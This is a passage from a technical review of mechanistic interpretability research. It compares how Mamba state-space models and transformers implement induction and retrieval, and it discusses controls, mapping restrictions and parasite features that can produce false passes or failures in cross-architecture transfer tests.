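### When keys and values are not adjacent

In Associative Treecall, the number of tokens between a key and its value varies, so a convolution that always mixes the same relative positions should be less useful. But Mamba with its convolutions matched or beat every other architecture at every width, and it still did the retrieval within a single layer. The convolution's role here is less clear, because Arora and colleagues report the interventions inside the layer only for ordinary associative recall.

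Without convolutions, Mamba scored 93.4% on Treecall at a width of 256. Based scored 92.2%, and BaseConv, a simple convolutional model, scored 89.7%. Restoring Mamba's activation at the value between the layers now recovered most of its performance, as in a transformer. Mamba had switched from performing both steps in one layer to performing them in two.

The scores exaggerate how well the models retrieve. The grammar makes some pairs more likely than others, so a model can often guess the answer from what it memorized in training. A separate experiment left a fifth of the possible query–answer combinations out of training. The transformer's accuracy was 95.6% on familiar combinations and 68.1% on new ones, while BaseConv barely generalized. A model can evidently score near 90% without much retrieval. The restoration results are more reliable because they concern only the performance a model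 loses when the key is corrupted.

It is also unclear why Mamba learned two-layer induction on Treecall but not on ordinary recall. Arora and colleagues suggest that a short, fixed filter is poorly suited to associations over variable distances. But the Treecall experiments also used a vocabulary of 20 tokens instead of 8,192, and 32 passes through the training data instead of 16. Either difference could have made the two-layer solution easier to find. Training Mamba without convolutions on ordinary recall with a very small vocabulary would help separate these explanations.

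### The off-by-one pattern in a pretrained model

These were small models, each trained on a single task. Wang and colleagues looked for induction in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model trained on ordinary text. They used path patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input and lets the change affect the output only along chosen paths. Their inputs were random sequences of the form [A][B]...[A], with 8 to 128 tokens between the two copies of A.

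They narrowed the search in three steps:

1. They replaced the SSM state just before the second A with the state from a text in which another token stood in B's place. In layer 17, this lowered the model's raw score for B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. In every other layer, it lowered the score by at most 2.2.
2. In layer 17, they replaced the convolution's output at single positions. At the token after B, the score fell by 9.1 to 16.8. At A and at B themselves, it hardly changed.
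3. They replaced the convolution's inputs. A change of B acted mainly through B's own position, and a change of A mainly through A's position.

Both A and B therefore enter the SSM at the token after B. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern, and it matches what happened in nine of the ten small recall models. In the recall experiment, Arora and colleagues corrupted only the key, so they could trace only the key. Wang and colleagues changed each half of the pair in turn and found that both halves reach the same position.

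### Naming the indirect object

The same shift appears in a larger model on a different task. The model reads text such as "Then Anna, Ben and Carl went to the park. Carl and Anna gave a ball to" and should continue with Ben, the indirect object. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the 48-layer Mamba-370M does this task, which it gets right in about 96% of cases.

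To find the layers that matter, the researchers first replaced each layer's input with its input from a prompt with one name changed. This had the largest effect in layers 0 and 39. They then stopped every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, and restored this ability to one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and every final set of restored layers also included layer 15. Only 18% of the sets included layer 0, so it probably processes each name mostly in place.

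Layer 39's convolution has a separate set of weights for each position in its window, so the researchers could patch each set separately. The weights applied to the previous token had the most effect, and they had it at the token after a name. So the convolution moves each name forward by one position before the SSM receives it.

To check this, they tried to overwrite names at the new position. They averaged the SSM's input over 50 to 100 examples of each name, then subtracted the average for the name in the text and added the average for another name. This changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the SSM reads the name from the token after it and that the model stores names in a form that simple addition can change.

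The circuit is only partly explained. Averages taken from the three name positions in the first sentence were interchangeable, but those from the second sentence were much less compatible with them. The model therefore seems to distinguish a repeated name from a first mention before the name reaches layer 39. That layer's convolution can't make the distinction because it effectively covers only three tokens. The weights for the fourth are always zero, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso attribute to a probable bug in Mamba's training code. An earlier layer must have compared the names, but they don't yet know how. They also leave open how the layers after 39 turn its output into an answer.

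### Where the three studies agree

All three studies find that information enters Mamba's SSM one token late. For recall, the key arrives together with the next key. In repeated sequences, A and B arrive at the token after B, and in the third task each name arrives at the token after it. Wang and colleagues also saw this last pattern in Mamba-130M. The agreement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because the models differ in size and Arora and colleagues trained theirs on a different task. But all of them are first-generation Mamba models, so the pattern may not extend to Mamba-2, let alone to other SSMs.

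The studies' findings differ more on what the shift accomplishes. For recall and repeated sequences, it brings both halves of a pair together, so the convolution acts as a previous-token head. In the indirect-object task, the convolution shifts a name onto a comma, "and" or a verb, and there is no obvious pair to join. Shifting seems to be a general property of Mamba's convolutions that is also useful for induction. A shifted token is therefore not enough to show that a model is performing the induction role, and neither is a head that attends to the previous token. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso can say why Mamba shifts tokens this way.

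### One shared mechanism or several

Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and SSMs share one retrieval mechanism, the gather and aggregate heads, while Arora and colleagues emphasize that architectures with similar accuracy can work differently inside. Bick and colleagues summarize the other study as finding that transformers retrieve through key–value associations and SSMs retrieve directly. They attribute the contradiction to the set-up, because Arora and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on synthetic tasks, while Bick and colleagues studied pretrained language models on natural benchmarks.

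The summary fits the interventions between layers but not the later interventions inside Mamba, which also showed an association followed by a lookup. The remaining disagreement is over whether the two steps take place in one layer or in two.

Pretraining alone doesn't explain that difference well. The model that Wang and colleagues studied was trained on text and had 24 layers, yet it performed both steps of induction in layer 17. The one-layer version therefore doesn't require a shallow network or synthetic training data. But their test inputs were still random tokens, so the task could explain the difference.

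The distance between the items plausibly explains this. In recall and in repeated sequences, the two items are adjacent, so one convolution can cover both. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to condense a whole option into the line break at its end. A four-token window ending at the line break after "B. Access Point" would probably start no earlier than the full stop and miss the letter B. A Mamba model would then have to use an SSM to gather the option and a later layer to choose among the options. If so, the same model could use one layer for adjacent pairs and two for longer segments.

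The Treecall results support this account only in part. Without convolutions, Mamba used two layers, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain the mechanism Bick and colleagues found in models trained on natural language. But with convolutions, Mamba retrieved in one layer even though keys and values were often apart. Falcon-Mamba-7B, the SSM Bick and colleagues studied that was not distilled from a transformer, would be a good model for a direct test. Researchers could vary the length of the answer options and see whether the number of critical layers rises from one to two.

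Both groups can be right about "the same mechanism" if they describe it at different levels of detail. Transformers and Mamba both associate items and then look one up. From this general description, one can predict that Mamba needs some way of mixing neighbouring tokens, but not where the association can be read. A tool that checked the value's position between layers would find the association in the recall transformer but not in Mamba.

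### Similar features do not establish a shared role

Researchers can also check whether two architectures learn the same features. They usually extract the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each of a model's activation vectors from a few features in a large learned dictionary. They then look for features in the two models that activate on the same tokens.

The correlations between Pythia and Mamba features given earlier come from one collection of web text. On the collection used for the main results in the 2025 version of their study, Wang and colleagues found somewhat lower values:

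| Best match for each Pythia feature, searched for in | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained with another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |

Random features of the same number and sparsity average below 0.2, so the similarity is real. The Mamba result falls 0.319 short of a perfect correlation, but only 0.044 of this shortfall comes with the change of architecture. A shortfall of 0.194 appears even when both autoencoders use the same model, and changing the random seed adds another 0.081.

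The closest matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Two models that process the same tokens may well both have a feature for an opening bracket, even if they use it differently. More complex features usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A low correlation doesn't prove that two features are different, because they can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples.

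A later study reports much stronger agreement, but its evidence is far weaker. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the largest overlap, measured as the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a Pythia feature.

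The matched features overlap only modestly, with scores from 0.23 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means they share about 58. The researchers counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after looking at the range of scores. They have no baseline from random pairs, and chance can produce scores this high. For example, a feature active on 38% of tokens has an overlap of 0.38 with any feature that is always active, whatever either of them represents.

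The Mamba dictionary was also smaller than the Pythia one, with 12,288 features against 32,768. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that a larger dictionary offers more chances of a match and may inflate the agreement. The smaller dictionary may also explain why one Mamba feature they describe responds to several unrelated kinds of formatting while its Pythia counterpart responds to one. The overlap scores give little support to their suggestion, based on these results, that interpretability methods developed for transformers will probably work well on SSMs.

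Even a perfect match between features would not establish the component's role, because it shows only that two models represent something at the same tokens, not how they compute it or which behaviour depends on it. The recall transformer and the recall Mamba both have the right answer available at the end of the text, so a comparison there might find nearly identical features in models that reached the answer differently. Both feature studies also read activations between layers, where the off-by-one step inside a Mamba layer can't be seen. Wang and colleagues found that step by intervening in the same model whose features had looked so similar to Pythia's.

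### Different circuits within one architecture

Two models can use different mechanisms for reasons other than their architectures. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether circuits recur across models. Researchers have found induction heads in many language models, but Zhong and colleagues found that two models with different initializations can learn qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock.

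The recall experiments contain a small example of such variation. If Arora and colleagues had trained only the one Mamba model that brings the key to the value, they would have missed the off-by-one pattern. Before attributing a difference to architecture, researchers need to compare several trained models of each kind to see whether the mechanism varies more between architectures than within them. The interventions between layers meet this condition reasonably well. Attention recovered at the value at all four widths where it learned the task, while Mamba did not do so at any width.

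## False passes, false failures and the controls that expose them

Mamba at first seemed not to use induction because Arora and colleagues looked for it between layers, when both steps happen inside a single layer. This was a false failure, since the target had the role but the test missed it. In a false pass, the predicted behaviour appears for some reason other than the role. Both errors have a few common causes, and each cause needs its own control.

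| Error | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | The change adds capacity or makes training easier | A placebo module of equal size that can't perform the role |
| False pass | The component helps, but not through the relation in the claim | A scrambled version of the role |
| False pass | Another mechanism earns the same score | Inputs on which the mechanisms disagree; ablation after the transfer |
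| False pass | The target inherited the mechanism through distillation | A target that never learned from the source |
| False pass | The same task selects the components and scores them | A held-out task; randomly chosen components |
| False pass | The definition of the role fits almost anything | A prediction fixed in advance, and a network that ought to fail |
| False failure | The inserted part reads or writes at the wrong scale or in the wrong coordinates | Graded doses; a translation fitted on other data |
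| False failure | An unexpected component has taken over the role | Interventions throughout the target, including inside layers |
| False failure | Several components share the role | Ablation of whole groups |
| False failure | Training was too short | Learning curves; a component known to work, trained equally long |
| False failure | The target has another valid solution | Interventions that identify it; a claim limited in advance to certain architectures |

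### Placebos, scrambled roles and doses

Almost any addition can help a network a little. Canon layers, for example, improved performance on tasks where easier induction could not be the main reason. A placebo module in the same place as the real one measures this general benefit. The single-token heads in the GLA language model were close to a placebo, since they differed from the full version only in how many tokens they compared.

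A bad placebo can produce a false pass. Suppose a host has a perplexity of 15.0, which falls to 14.8 with the real module and rises to 15.4 with the placebo. The real module beats the placebo by 0.6, but two thirds of that gap comes from the placebo harming the host. Researchers therefore need to compare both versions with the unchanged host.

A scrambled role is a stricter control because it keeps the component's structure and breaks only the relation being tested. For example, a scrambled n-gram head could search for earlier copies of tokens chosen at random from the text, instead of earlier copies of the current tokens. It would attend to about as few positions as the real head and process what it found with the same kind of learned matrices. If it helped as much as the real head, matching the current tokens could not be the reason.

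Researchers can also multiply the component's output by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and so on. An effect that grows steadily with the multiplier is hard to attribute to chance. For example, when Gu and colleagues enlarged the value of an added key, heads gradually stopped using it as a sink.

Doses also help catch false failures. Suppose a head writes vectors of length 1 into a residual stream whose vectors have length 10. In a host whose vectors have length 100, normalization shrinks the head's share of the input to later layers from about a tenth to about a hundredth. The head could then perform its role correctly and still have no visible effect.

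*Polymorphism Is Rotation* gives an example from small transformers that check whether brackets match. The training runs shared their input and output weights but differed inside. Three steering vectors from one run were tested in four others. One, which shifted the model's count of open brackets, worked about equally well in all five networks. Another needed roughly four times its original dose. The third had no effect in its own network at a dose of 0.5, but the same dose cut accuracy on the affected cases by about 18 percentage points in the others. A test at a single dose could have shown a success, a failure or damage, depending on the vector.

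### Checks on the finished network

A component can help a network learn and then no longer be used. Switching it off after training shows whether the finished network still depends on it. This test also guards against being misled by a coarse behavioural score. It works best when combined with inputs on which rival mechanisms give different answers, like the two-block sequences in the smeared-key follow-up.

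Ablating one component at a time can miss a role that several components share, as the retrieval heads do in the intact Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating groups solves this problem, but removing enough of any network will break it, so the fair comparison is with ablating random groups of the same size.

Retrieval-aware distillation also lacks a control with random components, and one of its scoring tasks was also used to rank the heads. Testing on a held-out task removes the direct advantage the chosen heads get from being selected on the test task, but it can't show whether other heads would have done as well.

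Inherited mechanisms are harder to control for, because distillation can produce a capable SSM with relatively little compute. The obvious control is an SSM trained without a transformer teacher, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B. Researchers could also distil from a teacher that lacks the role. A good candidate is the HAPAX transformer, whose training did little to reward copying. If a Mamba student of this teacher still developed strong copying, it would be very unlikely to have inherited that ability.

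When a transfer fails, the result alone doesn't identify which assumption was wrong (the Duhem problem). To narrow down the possible causes, researchers could insert a simple previous-token head as the component known to work. If it has no effect either, the cause is probably the embedding or the length of training. Learning curves also help by showing whether the role was still forming when training stopped, which would not count as a real failure.

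*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set a threshold in advance for how far a fully described small network could depart from its description. The network's departure exceeded the threshold by a factor of 1.74, and the paper reports a miss, so fixing the threshold in advance worked as intended. The paper also describes a decoy, made by blurring the output weights for bracket depth. The decoy's departure was almost a thousand times larger than the network's, so the measure can at least detect gross errors.

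Two of the paper's other tests show that a threshold isn't enough. They required the predicted effects of ablation to correlate above 0.99 with the measured ones, and the correlations were above 0.999. But any network would have passed, as the paper acknowledges, because the prediction method is mathematically equivalent to the measurement, apart from rounding. Before running a test, researchers should be able to name a network that would fail it.

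### How many explanations fit one small network

All these controls assume that we can tell whether two networks use the same mechanism, or at least which mechanism one of them uses. Méloux and colleagues show that the usual criteria fall far short of identifying even a single network's mechanism. In the XOR network described earlier, they searched for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that every neuron's activity agreed with its label and with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

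In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", for instance, or as "a without b, or b without a". They counted 56 such formulas that use AND, OR and negation and that a network of this depth could implement. They tested only two by hand and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

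These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms because they count the same algorithm placed in different neurons as different explanations. Placement hardly matters for a transfer test. But the network also matched two different algorithms perfectly, which is a problem for anyone who assumes there is a single intermediate step to transfer.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may be more constrained than a small XOR network, but they are also vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network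 that tells handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that the problem persists in larger networks.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and how to change it. This is reasonable for many purposes. Transfer tests can also apply this standard, because explanations that fit one network equally well may lead to different predictions about what would help another. Supplying the value of "both" should save a step in a network that computes XOR from that value, but should help less in one that uses "a without b".

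### Why a mapping has to be restricted

To say that a network implements an algorithm, one needs a mapping from its activations to the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the claim is relative to a class of allowed mappings. They compare two circuits that check whether two pairs of symbols either both match or both differ. The first circuit works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second works out whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four symbols. It never checks the second pair on its own, but its two results together determine whether that pair matches, so a reversible recoding turns the second circuit into the first. Whether the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm depends on whether one allows such recodings.

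Forbidding all recoding would be too strict, because trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. In a network that had learned this matching task, researchers found the expected algorithm only after rotating the activations.

Allowing every recoding is worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted reversible mappings, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

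1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

For example, suppose a network for XOR copies its two input bits into two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs 1 if they differ by more than 0.5. The proposed algorithm computes a variable $v$ that the network never computes, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and $v$ is 0.

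To pass an interchange intervention, the network has to give the algorithm's answer after $v$ takes its value from another input. The mapping can use one coordinate for $v$ and the other to record which of the four inputs the network received. Four combinations never occur naturally, and the mapping can assign each one to any unused hidden state that yields the desired answer:

| Input | Value of $v$ swapped in | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state assigned | Network's answer |
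|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 |

The network passes every intervention only because the mapping is a lookup table of the answers that the algorithm requires. One could make such a table for any other algorithm.

The trick also works in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models for a task like the one with Anna, Ben and Carl. The mappings reached 100% accuracy under interchange interventions even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score therefore didn't require the fifth assumption, that the network solves the task.

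These mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the held-out test used names that had not appeared in training. The same danger arises in a transfer test whenever researchers fit a translation between donor and host, which is why Zeng and colleagues needed their control with the linear map alone.

### Linear mappings and parasite features

Many researchers allow only linear mappings, which is enough to prevent a false pass in the XOR example. With a linear mapping, moving $v$ from (1, 1) to (0, 0) changes $h_1-h_2$ by some amount, and the reverse move changes it by the opposite amount. The difference starts at zero both times, so the network gives the same answer in both cases. The algorithm requires 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no linear mapping can pass.

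Linear mappings also gave more believable results on the language models. Their accuracy on the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mappings were near-perfect throughout. But even a linear mapping can produce evidence for a mechanism that the model doesn't have.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but that nothing else in the model uses. Another direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. For example, the state could be $(-1,-1)$ for "the man" and $(1,-1)$ for "the woman", where the first number is the neuron's value and the second is negative for singular. If a researcher treats the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ as the variable and swaps its value from the woman's sentence into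 the man's, the state moves to $(0,0)$, halfway towards a plural verb. A mapping that can stretch as well as rotate can move it the rest of the way, and the model then appears to follow the rule that women take plural verbs.

The researchers found such parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the nonsense rule about women and plurals appear to work. Their second case is more troubling because the rule is plausible. A benchmark had proposed that a model adding two-digit numbers computes whether the ones digits carry and then adjusts the tens digit. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but with the more flexible mapping the researchers found one that changed the answers as predicted.

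Two of the controls from the table exposed the false pass. Removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Accuracy therefore hardly depended on the mapped dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for an ablation. The researchers also tried a scrambled role, in which the carry shifts the sum by some number other than ten, and the same method found that role too. Llama may still compute a carry somewhere else, but this mapping is no evidence that it does.

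Researchers who transfer a component can also check whether the activity that distinguishes the inputs in the host is what drives its output. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects is the one that changes the verb, but in the two parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

### Comparing networks without describing their mechanisms

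Another reply to the problem of multiple explanations is to stop comparing single explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate this from samples:

1. Take network A and alter parts that don't affect the behaviour. This gives a variant that should still use A's algorithm.
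2. Measure whether A's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of network B. "Close" means that a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's and back with little error.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure $n$ times.

If $s$ is the number of times that a network was at least as close to its own variant as to the other network, the score is

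$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

There are $2n$ comparisons. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should win about half of them, so $s$ is near $n$ and the score is near 1. If the variant wins 190 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. For each algorithm, Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers with varying architectures and weights. Scores were high for pairs of transformers with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore separates broad strategies very well but related algorithms less sharply.

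It also gave sensible results on trained language models. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to name the indirect object. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models looked unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, for unclear reasons.

The criterion doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the behaviour. For the language models, that information came from the earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva also prove an upper bound on the distance between two algorithms:

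$$d_{\text{interp}}\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the networks' activations, and each $\kappa$ measures how far apart two implementations of the same algorithm can be. The error terms cover differences in the networks' outputs and imperfections in the measurement. The $\kappa$ terms matter most for transfer tests. Similar activations are strong evidence that two networks share an algorithm if it allows few implementations, as "attach the key at the value's position, then look it up" does, but much weaker evidence if it allows many, as "associate two items, then look one up" does.

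Different architectures can also produce a false mismatch. Comparing layer activations position by position might classify Mamba and a transformer as different even though both perform induction in the broad sense.

### When only the coordinates differ

Two networks can also share a mechanism exactly and still have incompatible parts. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the network computes the same function. Suppose one layer writes $(3,1)$ and the next reads the first number with the vector $(1,0)$, which gives 3. After a quarter turn, the first layer writes $(-1,3)$ and the next reads it with $(0,1)$, which again gives 3. But the original reader would get $-1$ in the rotated network. The component itself doesn't carry over to the rotated network, but a correct description of the mechanism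 does, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows for reversible translations in general.

Training the same architecture twice seems to have much the same effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their random seed. By a common similarity score, at least 99% of the features in the middle layers had a match in the other models. Yet one model's sparse autoencoder, applied to another's activations, reconstructed them worse in most layers than predicting the average would. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, raised the share of variation that the autoencoder captured to between 85% and 99%. The rotations looked like random ones. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the theoretical value for a random rotation in this space is 32.00.

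The high similarity score could have led to a false pass, and the failed reconstruction to a false failure. But a rotation explains only part of the difference between the models. Correcting for it raised the average correlation between a feature's activations in one model and in another from less than 0.08 to only 0.25 to 0.44 across layers. In the small bracket-matching transformers, the effects of ablating components in one network correlated only moderately with those in another, at 0.52 to 0.69 after alignment. These networks behaved almost identically, so they may well have split the computation differently among their components. The largest models tested are also tiny by current standards.

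In a transfer between architectures, the host's vectors may have a different number of dimensions from the donor's, so researchers need a more general linear translation. That added generality makes parasite features more likely. A reasonable safeguard is to fit the translation on ordinary text unrelated to the test, freeze it, and send both the real component and a placebo through it.

### Measuring error rates on networks with known mechanisms

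Researchers could measure how often transfer tests go wrong by running them on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) makes this possible for simple algorithms by compiling programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained weights, so a test may do better on them than on real models. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) addresses this with small transformers trained so that their internal steps follow a known circuit.

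The calibration by Sun and Toneva combines the two approaches. They wrote their six algorithms in RASP and produced the variants with the training method of Gupta and colleagues. This comes close to measuring error rates, but all 600 networks are transformers, and they tested whether two networks share an algorithm, not whether a component still works after it is moved into another network.

To measure error rates for transfer between architectures, one group could prepare source networks whose components have known roles and write true and false claims about them. A second group, without knowing which claims are true, would test each one in an SSM. The false claims should be plausible, such as describing a previous-token head as an induction head, because absurd claims would make the test look more reliable than it is. The two error rates are the share of false claims that pass and the share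 of true claims that fail.

RASP programs don't compile into SSMs, so the targets must be prepared another way. Training a network to follow a known circuit only requires activations that one can swap between inputs. SSMs have those too, so the method might work for them with some changes.

Such a study would need many networks. If none of 20 false claims passed, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If 10 of 100 passed, the rate would probably be between 5.5% and 17%. In that range, if true claims passed 80% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to between 0.82 and 0.94. These figures would apply only to claims like those in the study, and large language models contain mechanisms that nobody yet knows how to write as a short program.
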